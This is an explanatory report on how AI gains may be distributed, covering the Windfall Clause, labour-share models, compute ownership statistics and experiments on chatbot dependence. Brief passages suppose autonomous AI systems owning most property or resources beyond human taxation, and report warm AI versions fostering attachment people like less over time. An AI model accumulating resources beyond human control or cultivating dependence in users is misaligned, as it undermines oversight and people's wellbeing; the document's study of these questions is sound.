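*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, introduced the idea of a windfall threshold for AI. It proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity, and that they make this promise before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. It defined a windfall as profit that a company could not earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. To turn this into a rule, it compared each company's profit with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year.

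| Profit as a share of GWP | Donation, as a share of the profit within the bracket |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1% | 1% |
| 1 to 10% | 20% |
| 10 to 100% | 50% |

The brackets work like income tax brackets. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in a year when GWP is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.4 trillion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit. Since the top rate is 50 percent, a company always keeps part of any extra profit and has a reason to earn more.

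American law requires managers to act in their company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that managers could still promise a gift of this size, because courts judge such a promise by its expected cost when it was made. They assume a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060, discount future payments by 10 percent a year, and put the expected cost at about $650 million. (The inputs they state give closer to $1 billion.) The largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave $414 million, in the same 2010 dollars. Similarly, the share options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 were reasonable pay at the time, though he had made $5.3 billion from them by 2013.

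O'Keefe and colleagues concede that having governments tax the windfall might be better overall, but a windfall clause needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and it can send money across borders. They also worry that companies would find loopholes or break the promise.

Another limit is that the brackets apply to each company separately. Ten companies that each earn 1 percent of GWP would together owe 0.09 percent of it, while a single company with the same total profit would owe 1.8 percent, 20 times as much. The clause also applies equally whether a company belongs to one family or to millions of people saving for retirement. Later proposals treat the clause as one tool among several. Korinek and Lockwood list it, next to public investment funds, among the measures to take before AI displaces most workers.

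### The labour share and substitution

Most households now live on wages, so who gains from AI depends heavily on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. It has stayed near 60 percent for a long time. Whether machines lower it depends on how easily firms can use them in place of workers.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. In the standard model, with K for the amount of capital, L for the amount of labour and b for a constant that reflects the technology,

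capital income / labour income = b × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When capital grows faster than labour, capital's share of income rises if σ is above 1, because the exponent is then positive, and labour's share rises if σ is below 1.

Suppose 40 percent of an economy's income goes to capital and 60 percent to labour, and capital per worker then quadruples. The labour share falls to 43 percent if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 2, and rises to 86 percent if σ is 0.5. Wages rise in both cases because each worker has more equipment to use, so a falling labour share does not prove that workers earn less.

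Trammell and Patel illustrate σ below 1 with a desert where a few people own all the wells. Any one owner can earn more by digging another well. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and they earn less than before. Trammell and Patel argue that this has generally been true of capital, since a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, and they cite a review of 77 studies in support. Robots that need no human hands would be different because each additional one would still be useful, so σ would rise above 1.

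### A worked example

This matters for inequality because people own very unequal amounts of capital. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) argue in *Uneven Growth* that the benefits of automation in general go to owners of capital as well as to highly skilled workers.

Suppose national income is 100 and labour gets 60, spread evenly over the population. The top tenth of people own 70 percent of the capital. They receive 6 in wages and 28 from capital, or 34 in total, and everyone else receives 66. AI then raises income to 300 while labour still gets 60. The last column adds a public fund that holds 30 percent of all capital, taken in equal proportion from every owner, and pays everyone the same dividend.

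| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and a public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Labour income | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Top tenth | 34 | 174 | 130.8 |
| Everyone else | 66 | 126 | 169.2 |
| Everyone else's share | 66% | 42% | 56.4% |

With AI and no fund, the top tenth get 6 in wages plus 70 percent of the 240 that goes to capital. Everyone else's income almost doubles, but their share of the total falls by 24 percentage points.

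The fund receives 72 of the capital income and pays a tenth of it, 7.2, to the top tenth. The top tenth also receives 117.6 from its own capital and 6 in wages. Everyone else gets 43.2 more than they would without a fund, but their share is still below the original 66 percent. The fund would have to hold half of all capital to restore that share.

The example assumes that wages stay at 60, which is what happens if machines are perfect substitutes for workers and capital grows sixfold without any fall in its return. If wages disappeared, everyone else would own 30 percent of the capital and so receive 30 percent of all income, or 90 out of 300. That is more than their original 66, but only because national income would have grown past 220, the level at which they would break even without wages. Below that, both their income and their share of the total would fall.

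The figure for "everyone else" is also an average. Without a fund, a household that owns no capital gets no more income than before, and it gains only if AI makes the things it buys cheaper. About a quarter of Americans own no capital.

### What happens to wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages directly. They divide work into small tasks that differ in complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do more complex ones as technology improves. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of any one limits total output.

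The table applies their basic equations to invented numbers. There is one unit of labour, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour on any task that machines can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| Tasks that machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 98% |
| 50% | 3 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 3 | 3.57 | 2.04 | 57% |
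| 75% | 3 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 90% | 19 | 19.00 | 3.61 | 19% |
| 100% | 19 | 20.00 | 1.00 | 5% |

Automation raises wages at first, because the economy produces more and still needs people for the other tasks. Wages then fall as workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Once machines can do 75 percent of tasks, there are more than enough workers for the rest, so some have to compete with machines, and all workers earn only what a machine would.

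More capital makes workers scarce again. With 19 units of capital, wages don't fall to the machine's level until machines can do 95 percent of tasks, so a worker still earns 3.61 when machines can do 90 percent. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Under full automation, the wage drops to 1 however much capital there is. In the last row, output is 13 times as high as in the first row, but the wage is a third lower.

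In Korinek and Suh's model, the effect on wages depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. The human brain has finite computing power, which suggests a limit exists. In that case, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. If there is no limit and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh simulate one scenario in which full automation takes 20 years and another in which it takes five. Output grows about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.

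Other changes to the model can soften or worsen this. A fixed supply of minerals would slow growth and lower wages further, while automating research would raise the returns to everything, including labour. A society can also reserve some jobs for people, such as priests and judges, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Slowing automation would help workers too, but the amount of lost output would grow. Wages after AGI therefore depend partly on political choices, and a vision should state which jobs, if any, its society keeps for people.

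### The dispute over inequality after full automation

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit unless war or strong redistribution interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital pushed up wages and lowered the return on capital, but will be right once machines can replace workers.

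Trammell and Patel's argument depends on compounding. Suppose two families each own 100 and earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests 80 percent of its income and the other 40 percent, so their wealth grows by 8 and 4 percent a year. After 50 years the first family has about 4,690 and the second about 711. Both are much richer, but the first family's share of their combined wealth has risen from 50 to 87 percent. Wages don't rise to narrow the gap. They add that the fastest-growing AI companies tend to stay private, where small investors can't buy shares, so the richest would probably earn higher returns as well. Poor countries would suffer too, since they have caught up by using their cheap labour more productively.

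A related argument is that AGI would let money buy more than it does now. A billionaire today can pay for a research laboratory but may fail to recognise or attract the best researchers. If the best researcher were an AI system, anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of it. People without capital would lose their main source of influence, because employers and states would no longer need their work. Those who were rich when AGI arrived might keep their advantage permanently, a form of lock-in, even if everyone lived in comfort.

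Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, answers that people have feared replacement by machines for hundreds of years. Comparative advantage partly supports the title's claim. If AI systems are 1,000 times better than people at designing chips but only ten times better at gardening, and computing power is limited, it is more efficient to leave the gardening to people. But this guarantees only that the wage is above zero, not that it will pay for food.

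The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. People keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. Fast progress makes machines obsolete quickly. If hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, a new machine has to earn 33 percent a year. Capital can outgrow labour without limit only if new machines always earn that much, however many there already are. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps when capital's share is 60 or 70 percent.

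Albrecht is right that a high elasticity isn't enough, but obsolescence may be a weaker brake than his arithmetic suggests. Machines lose value partly because newer ones do more for the same price, so the same savings also buy more capacity every year. A capital share of 70 percent would already produce most of the shift in the worked example.

### Whether people will still pay for people

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas starts from demand. As American farms became more productive, food took up a smaller part of people's budgets and spending moved to other things. Farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent now. Imas expects AI to have the same effect on everything that machines can make, with spending moving to what he calls the relational sector, where the human is part of what the customer pays for, as with teachers, nurses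 and therapists. In his experiment on art prints, being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to that of a print made with AI. He claims that the labour share won't fall to zero, but not that it will stay where it is.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, contains a formula for this possibility. Suppose that a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human-made goods L is

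u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods up to 1. L stays at 1 because the number of people is fixed, while K grows. If prices reflect how much people value a little more of each good, human-made goods get 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. Their share rises because people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

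Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Machines will probably keep producing new kinds of goods, so people won't tire of machine-made goods as they do in the formula. In a 2026 conversation with Patel, he gave the example of someone in Mongolia in 1400, who might have expected machines to make horses and yogurt so plentiful that people would spend all their money on singers. Some spending, such as military spending, is competitive, and countries may never feel that they have enough. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, so someone with a far better alternative might not sit through a play even if the ticket were free.

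Whether Imas or Trammell is right depends on how quickly people tire of what machines make, and Imas said in the same conversation that economists don't have the data to tell. A vision's author can assume an answer. If the author says that people in the vision mostly work in care, teaching and the arts, an evaluator should check that the vision explains why customers still prefer humans for that work.

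### Who counts as an owner

All of these models assume that people own the machines. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel take this for granted, and that they also assume property rights will survive and people will still be able to manage their investments when AI systems are much smarter than they are. He expects that if AI systems could own property, they would soon own nearly everything. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson doubts that it would be a problem if capital took all the income.

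Mowshowitz also disputes that inequality would be bad even if the assumptions held. He would be happy to have 1,000 times his present wealth and not age, even if someone else owned galaxies. But he accepts that people are often right to fear great wealth because it turns into power, which is close to the republican view of freedom.

### Taxes and public funds

Trammell and Patel recommend a high and progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners can't avoid it by moving their capital. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying. If savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax means a machine must earn 10 percent before tax. Savers therefore fund fewer machines, workers have less equipment, and wages fall. His conclusion depends on savers refusing to accept a lower return, and it leaves out the tax revenue, which, as Mowshowitz points out, the government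 could give to workers. When wages are only a small part of income, an equal share of the revenue could easily exceed the wages workers lose.

Korinek and Lockwood think governments should mainly tax consumption once wages shrink. In their model, a constant 25 percent tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, and it doesn't discourage saving. But a billionaire who spends little would pay little and keep control of their companies, so this tax does more to equalise living standards than to spread power.

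They also consider a later stage, in which autonomous AI systems use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. There would then be too little consumption to tax. They treat the AI systems' capital like a stock of fish, from which people can take some each year and leave the rest to grow. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. This assumes that people can still collect taxes from the AI systems.

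A public wealth fund makes the public an owner. The government buys shares in AI companies with tax revenue, or companies donate them, and the fund pays for public services or equal dividends. Korinek and Lockwood value such funds partly as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund earns modest returns, and if AI replaces most workers, it earns a lot just as wage tax revenue falls sharply. But if share prices already reflect the expected gains from AI when the fund buys at full price, it gets only an ordinary return unless AI does better than investors expected. The redistribution then comes mostly from the people whose taxes bought the shares.

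In the worked example, a 30 percent tax on capital income, paid out equally, would give everyone the same income as the 30 percent fund would. The two differ in control, because the fund also holds 30 percent of the votes in companies. Korinek and Lockwood describe another option, universal basic capital, under which each person owns shares directly. That would spread the votes more widely, but people could sell their shares and be left with nothing. Trammell and Patel suggest that preventing this might require a limit on how fast people may spend their capital.

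A large fund also complicates the measure of ownership concentration. The fund in the example would probably be the largest single owner in the country, so the share held by the ten largest owners could rise even as incomes became more equal. An evaluator would again need to know who can overrule the owner, in this case whether citizens can remove the people who run the fund.

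## Statistics: who owns AI now and where its gains go

In the worked example with the public fund, the top tenth's 70 percent share of capital was an illustrative figure. The real figure for AI depends on which asset one counts, because chips, data centres, trained models and company shares have different owners. Votes in a company also don't always go with its shares. Some researchers have proposed combining such measures into one score, as in the AI Power Disparity Index, but the separate measures can give very different answers.

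### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI is best documented for chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, or "compute", at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These five companies are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

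Most owners don't publish how many chips they have, so Epoch starts from total sales, which it estimates from average prices and the revenue of Nvidia and other chip designers. It then converts every chip to H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second relative to Nvidia's H100. Google's seventh-generation chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Dividing the chips among owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one pays. Epoch AI splits that half using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the companies' spending. Analysts' figures for 2024 implied that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part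 of Meta's fast-growing capital spending. Epoch found this implausible and raised the 2025 share to about 13 percent. Epoch assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those two companies.

Epoch AI's count leaves out chips smuggled into China, although 100,000 extra H100s would add only about half a percentage point to China's share of a world total near 20 million. It includes chips when the seller records the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Its common unit is based on a chip's specifications, not its speed on real work. In its newsletter, Epoch estimated that the same five companies had about two-thirds of world compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The two series of estimates rise by similar amounts but differ by about four percentage points, so a change of a point or two would mean little.

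A company can also own chips without owning the building that houses them. Oracle leases its data centres, so its share would be much smaller in a count of buildings than in a count of chips. Epoch AI assigns compute to companies "informally", without strict legal or financial criteria. Some of the compute it attributes to a technology company may partly belong to a data-centre developer or outside investors, and a company may have pledged a data centre it owns outright as security for a loan.

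### What a concentration index adds

A top-five share is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how it is divided among the five. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) instead, which is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share. The index is 10,000 (100²) for a single owner and 100 for a hundred equal owners. Squaring gives large owners much more weight than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same index.

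All four cases in the table have a top-five share of 71 percent. The third uses rough shares based on Epoch's estimates for the individual companies, and the other three cases are invented.

| How the five divide 71% | Points from the five | Equivalent number of equal owners |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2% each | 1,008 | 9.9 |
| 25%, then four with 11.5% | 1,154 | 8.7 |
| 25%, 17.5%, 12.5%, 11%, 5% | 1,234 | 8.1 |
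| 55%, then four with 4% | 3,089 | 3.2 |

The remaining 29 percent also adds points. In the third case, no other owner can hold more than Oracle's 5 percent, so it adds at most 141 points and the total stays below 1,400.

US antitrust officials treat a market as moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, they presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30 percent of the market. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a legal bulletin on the third quarter of 2026, still treats these guidelines as current.

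By this standard, ownership of AI compute is only moderately concentrated. Five owners with about 14 percent each would leave a buyer with several large alternatives, which matters most for prices. A merger could quickly change this. Combining two owners with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, since (a + b)² is a² + b² + 2ab. If Google and Meta merged, the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 11, or 550 points, to 1,784 before counting the smaller owners. The merged company would hold 36 percent, so officials would presume harm even if the index stayed under 1,800.

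These thresholds are designed to detect power over prices, but ownership matters here mainly as a source of power over people. Five companies that compete hard for customers can still lobby for the same laws, and an index of 1,200 doesn't show whether they do. The top-five share might therefore be more informative for someone worried about political power, and the HHI for someone worried about a single dominant company. The trend looks similar on both measures. If the top five had equal shares, the rise from 63 to 71 percent would increase their contribution to the HHI by about 200 points, from 794.

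Chip design is much more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65 percent of the roughly 20 million sold by all designers. Nvidia's share alone contributes about 4,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A vision that spreads data-centre ownership widely could still depend on one chip supplier.

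### Owners and users

Many companies that build the most advanced AI own hardly any of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
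|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The quality of the evidence varies. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch used this to estimate its number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million chips, close to the figure in the table. For Anthropic, Epoch relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between AI research, advertising and other products.

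The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide if new chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. The five therefore used about 38 percent of the world's working compute on the first assumption, or about half on the second. Other parts of Google and Meta used some of the rest, for example to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and smaller AI developers probably used some too.

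The index depends heavily on which total the shares are calculated from. The five developers' shares of the 16 million chips in operation contribute only about 325 points, while their shares of the compute they use between them give about 2,200, well into the highly concentrated range. Adding Chinese and smaller developers would lower the second figure. A figure close to it would still be more relevant to the question of who could train the most powerful models, because many of the world's other AI chips do unrelated work.

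Renting also makes it harder to say who has power over whom. A cloud company could decline to renew a developer's contract. On the republican view of freedom, this makes the developer dependent even if the company always renews. Developers reduce the risk by renting from several owners. Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year for a whole data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one. The cloud companies need such customers too, since few others could pay for chips on this scale.

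The use of compute may become more concentrated even if its ownership doesn't. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of world compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. The same hyperscalers could own the chips throughout, in which case the ownership indicator would not change.

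Trained models are even harder to count. A company can own a closed model outright and charge for every use. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone with enough hardware can run it, and who holds the copyright matters little. A model index would need a measure of use or revenue and would have to treat open models separately.

### Who owns the companies

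The hyperscalers belong to shareholders, many of whom are ordinary savers. According to the US Federal Reserve, 58 percent of American families owned some company stock in 2022, including through retirement accounts, but most of them owned little. The Federal Reserve's wealth statistics for recent years show that the richest tenth of households held close to nine-tenths of all household holdings of shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half held about 1 percent. The 70 percent in the worked example is closer to the richest tenth's share of all wealth, which includes homes. If AI's gains reach people mainly through company profits, they will be distributed more unequally than total wealth.

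Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, which run index funds for millions of savers, together hold around a fifth of the shares of a typical large American company, including direct competitors in AI. Statistics that count these managers as the owners show three firms with a large stake in nearly every large American company, while statistics that count the savers show far more owners, though the rich still hold most of the value. Both counts are correct, because the savers receive the returns while the managers usually cast the votes. Economists disagree about whether such overlapping stakes make companies compete less.

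Founders can hold a larger share of a company's votes than of its stock. If a founder owns 130 of a company's 1,000 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 870, with one vote each, the founder has 13 percent of the shares but 60 percent of the votes (1,300 of 2,170). Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to this, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, in 2025. Epoch estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute. Zuckerberg, Page and Brin could therefore outvote all the other shareholders in the companies that own this compute, although they own a much smaller part of the companies' wealth.

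OpenAI also separates ownership from control. When it reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint the board, while Microsoft held about 27 percent without that right. A vision that promises "broad ownership" of AI companies may mean that many people receive dividends, that many have votes, or both, so an evaluator should record dividends and votes separately.

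### Workers' share of income

The labour share is the best official statistic on how the surplus is distributed. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income (the total that workers, businesses and others earn from production) in the third quarter of 2026. On current figures, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of it. Domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 percent, compared with an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic.

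The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in that quarter. Total income was about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is worth about $330 billion. The labour share of income peaked at about 58 percent in 1970. If it were still at that level, employees would receive roughly $2.8 trillion more a year, with total income unchanged.

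A second official measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), puts the labour share higher, at 53.0 percent for the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of output, and leaves out government, non-profit organisations and households. It also includes an estimated wage for self-employed people. Both measures are below the round figure of 60 percent that economists often use in models.

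Data revisions can change even a record low. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported 52.9 percent for the second quarter as the lowest in the series. After a revision of the national accounts in September, the record low became the third quarter's 53.0 percent, so the revised second-quarter figure must be at least 53.0 percent. Comparing the two headline figures would wrongly suggest a slight rise.

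Pay has kept growing even as workers' share of the value they produce has fallen. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.5 percent, or 1.0 percent after adjusting for consumer prices. Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 2.4 percent. If businesses raised their prices by more than that, workers' share went down.

The labour share leaves out income that workers receive in other forms. Partners in law firms and hedge funds often take their earnings as business profits, which is how the US accounts record them. Workers also own some of the companies whose profits are growing. But for most households, this income offsets little of what they lose when the labour share falls. Suppose the poorer nine-tenths of households get 65 cents of every dollar of wages. They get about 10 cents of every dollar that goes to household shareholders.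 If one percentage point of national income moves from wages to profits, they lose about $215 billion and get back about $33 billion, ignoring taxes and foreign shareholders.

### What users gain

Wages and profits both leave out consumer surplus. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI through an online experiment, in which American adults chose between keeping access for a month and giving it up for varying payments. Users valued a month's access at $98 on average. Across roughly 82 million users, that is about $97 billion for 2024, compared with the roughly $7 billion that leading AI companies earned from generative AI in the United States that year.

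If that estimate is right, users received most of the direct gain, as happened with the railways. But people tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, which pushes the estimate up. Rich people also ask for more than poor people who need the service just as much, so the total gives more weight to what the rich want. It also leaves out losses, such as the fees lawyers lose in the earlier example of AI-written wills. Finally, the estimate is for 2024, and use has grown a great deal since.

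People who don't use AI gain little of this kind directly, so the share of people using it in each country is a rough guide to how widely the gains spread. Microsoft's researchers estimated that about one in six people of working age worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025, with about 25 percent using it in richer countries and 14 percent in poorer ones. The share exceeded 60 percent in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore but was 28 percent in the United States, where the five largest chip owners have their headquarters, so a country's rank is a poor guide to how much AI its companies own. The estimates rely on data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, so small gaps between countries mean little. They also count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month the same as someone who runs a business with it.

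### How much of the change comes from AI

A falling labour share shows an effect of AI only if it would have fallen less without AI. In the United States, the labour share has been falling since the 1970s, and the fall sped up in the 2000s, well before generative AI. Economists have blamed cheaper computers, imports from countries such as China, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital, and very productive companies that employ few workers taking over markets. Since the end of 2000, according to the Hindustan Times article, output per hour has risen by 66 percent and real hourly pay by 25 percent. Part of that gap exists because official statistics adjust the two figures for inflation differently.

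The faster fall in recent years is harder to explain. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis thinks AI could already be contributing, because it can do some of the work of highly paid people. Computer science graduates, for instance, might still find jobs, but lower-paid ones. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute attributes most of the decline to workers' lack of bargaining power. Neither estimates how much of the decline is due to AI.

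AI could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. Technology companies now earn about 30 percent of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from less than 20 percent before the pandemic. They employ few people relative to their profits. In 2025, Google's parent company made about six times as much profit as Walmart with fewer than a tenth as many employees. When profits shift towards such companies, the national labour share falls even if every company pays its own workers the same share of its income as before.

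Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, may be the clearest case. Its employees received 41.27 percent of gross domestic product in 2025, the lowest share on record, down from 43.03 percent a year earlier. According to 聯合新聞網's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高*, an official at Taiwan's statistics agency attributed the fall to the AI boom, which has expanded an electronics industry that needs a lot of equipment and relatively few workers. The official added that households receive some of the profits as dividends, so the labour share is an incomplete measure of who gains.

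Employees get 32.7 percent of the value produced in Taiwanese manufacturing and 47.3 percent in services. A shift from services to manufacturing could explain the whole 1.76-point fall in the overall labour share only if it covered about 12 percent of the economy in a single year. That is unlikely, so much of the fall probably happened within industries, for example because chipmakers grew faster than other manufacturers or because their profits rose faster than their wages.

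Accounting adds to the effect while companies are still building. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chipmaker spends $12 billion to produce chips and sells them for $40 billion. It records a profit of $28 billion at once, but the buyer spreads the cost over five years and so reports only $8 billion less profit in the first. Together the two companies report $20 billion more profit that year, even if nobody has used the chips yet. In each of the next four years, their combined profit is $8 billion lower unless the chips earn money. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so this could account for a noticeable part of the current boom in profits.

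This part of the change would fade if companies stopped building, whereas a fall caused by machines doing people's work would probably last. One way to tell them apart is to compare industries that sell AI equipment with industries that mainly use AI. If the labour share kept falling in the industries that use AI, and fell furthest where AI does the most work, that would be better evidence that machines are replacing workers than any national figure. Official national figures combine both kinds of industry, so they can serve as a starting value for comparing visions but not as an estimate of what AI has done so far.

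## Experiments: how AI use changes relationships and self-direction

Governments publish the labour share every quarter, but no comparable official statistic measures how much people depend on AI systems or whether they still direct their own lives. Psychologists and computer scientists have had to build scales for both, mostly from questionnaires and tests of what people can do without help.

These experiments can also show what causes a change, whereas a falling labour share doesn't show its own cause. If researchers randomly assign people to different AI systems, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the AI. But the experiments last between a few minutes and four weeks, which is a weakness because a vision describes how a whole society lives for decades.

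### Dependence, loneliness and time with other people

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked). Questionnaires then measured four outcomes:

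| Outcome | Scale | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Feeling isolated, however many people one sees |
| Socialising | 0 to 5 | More contact with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Distress when apart from the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | Compulsive use that harms the rest of one's life |

Over the four weeks, people in all groups became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so the time of year could explain these tiny changes. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than their starting scores predicted. But they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more.

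The randomly assigned groups give better evidence of cause, but the results are mixed. Among people who talked for the same length of time, those with the expressive voice scored 0.11 lower on dependence than those who typed. But the expressive voice also made people talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4), so comparing people who talked for equal times leaves out part of its effect. People who discussed personal topics became a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also a little less dependent.

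After a week, dependence averaged 1.45 out of 5. Most people scored near the bottom of the scale, and the average gives little information about the few who scored higher. An evaluator would learn more from the percentage of people who scored above a high cutoff.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether an AI system's behaviour makes people attached to it. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. With it they made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults one version each to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

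On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the warmer versions of the AI were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones. They were also 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future, and 14 points closer to seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool. Their emotional and social health was no better.

Kirk and colleagues separate liking an experience from wanting more of it. In the first conversation, people found the warmer versions of the AI 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at parting grew over the same period. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person joins this group for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. A questionnaire about whether people enjoy their AI companions would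 not detect this pattern.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also let participants say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took extra time and earned them nothing. About 44 percent did, and the odds were twice as high as among people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. But people also said goodbye to the coldest version quite often, so the test may partly measure politeness.

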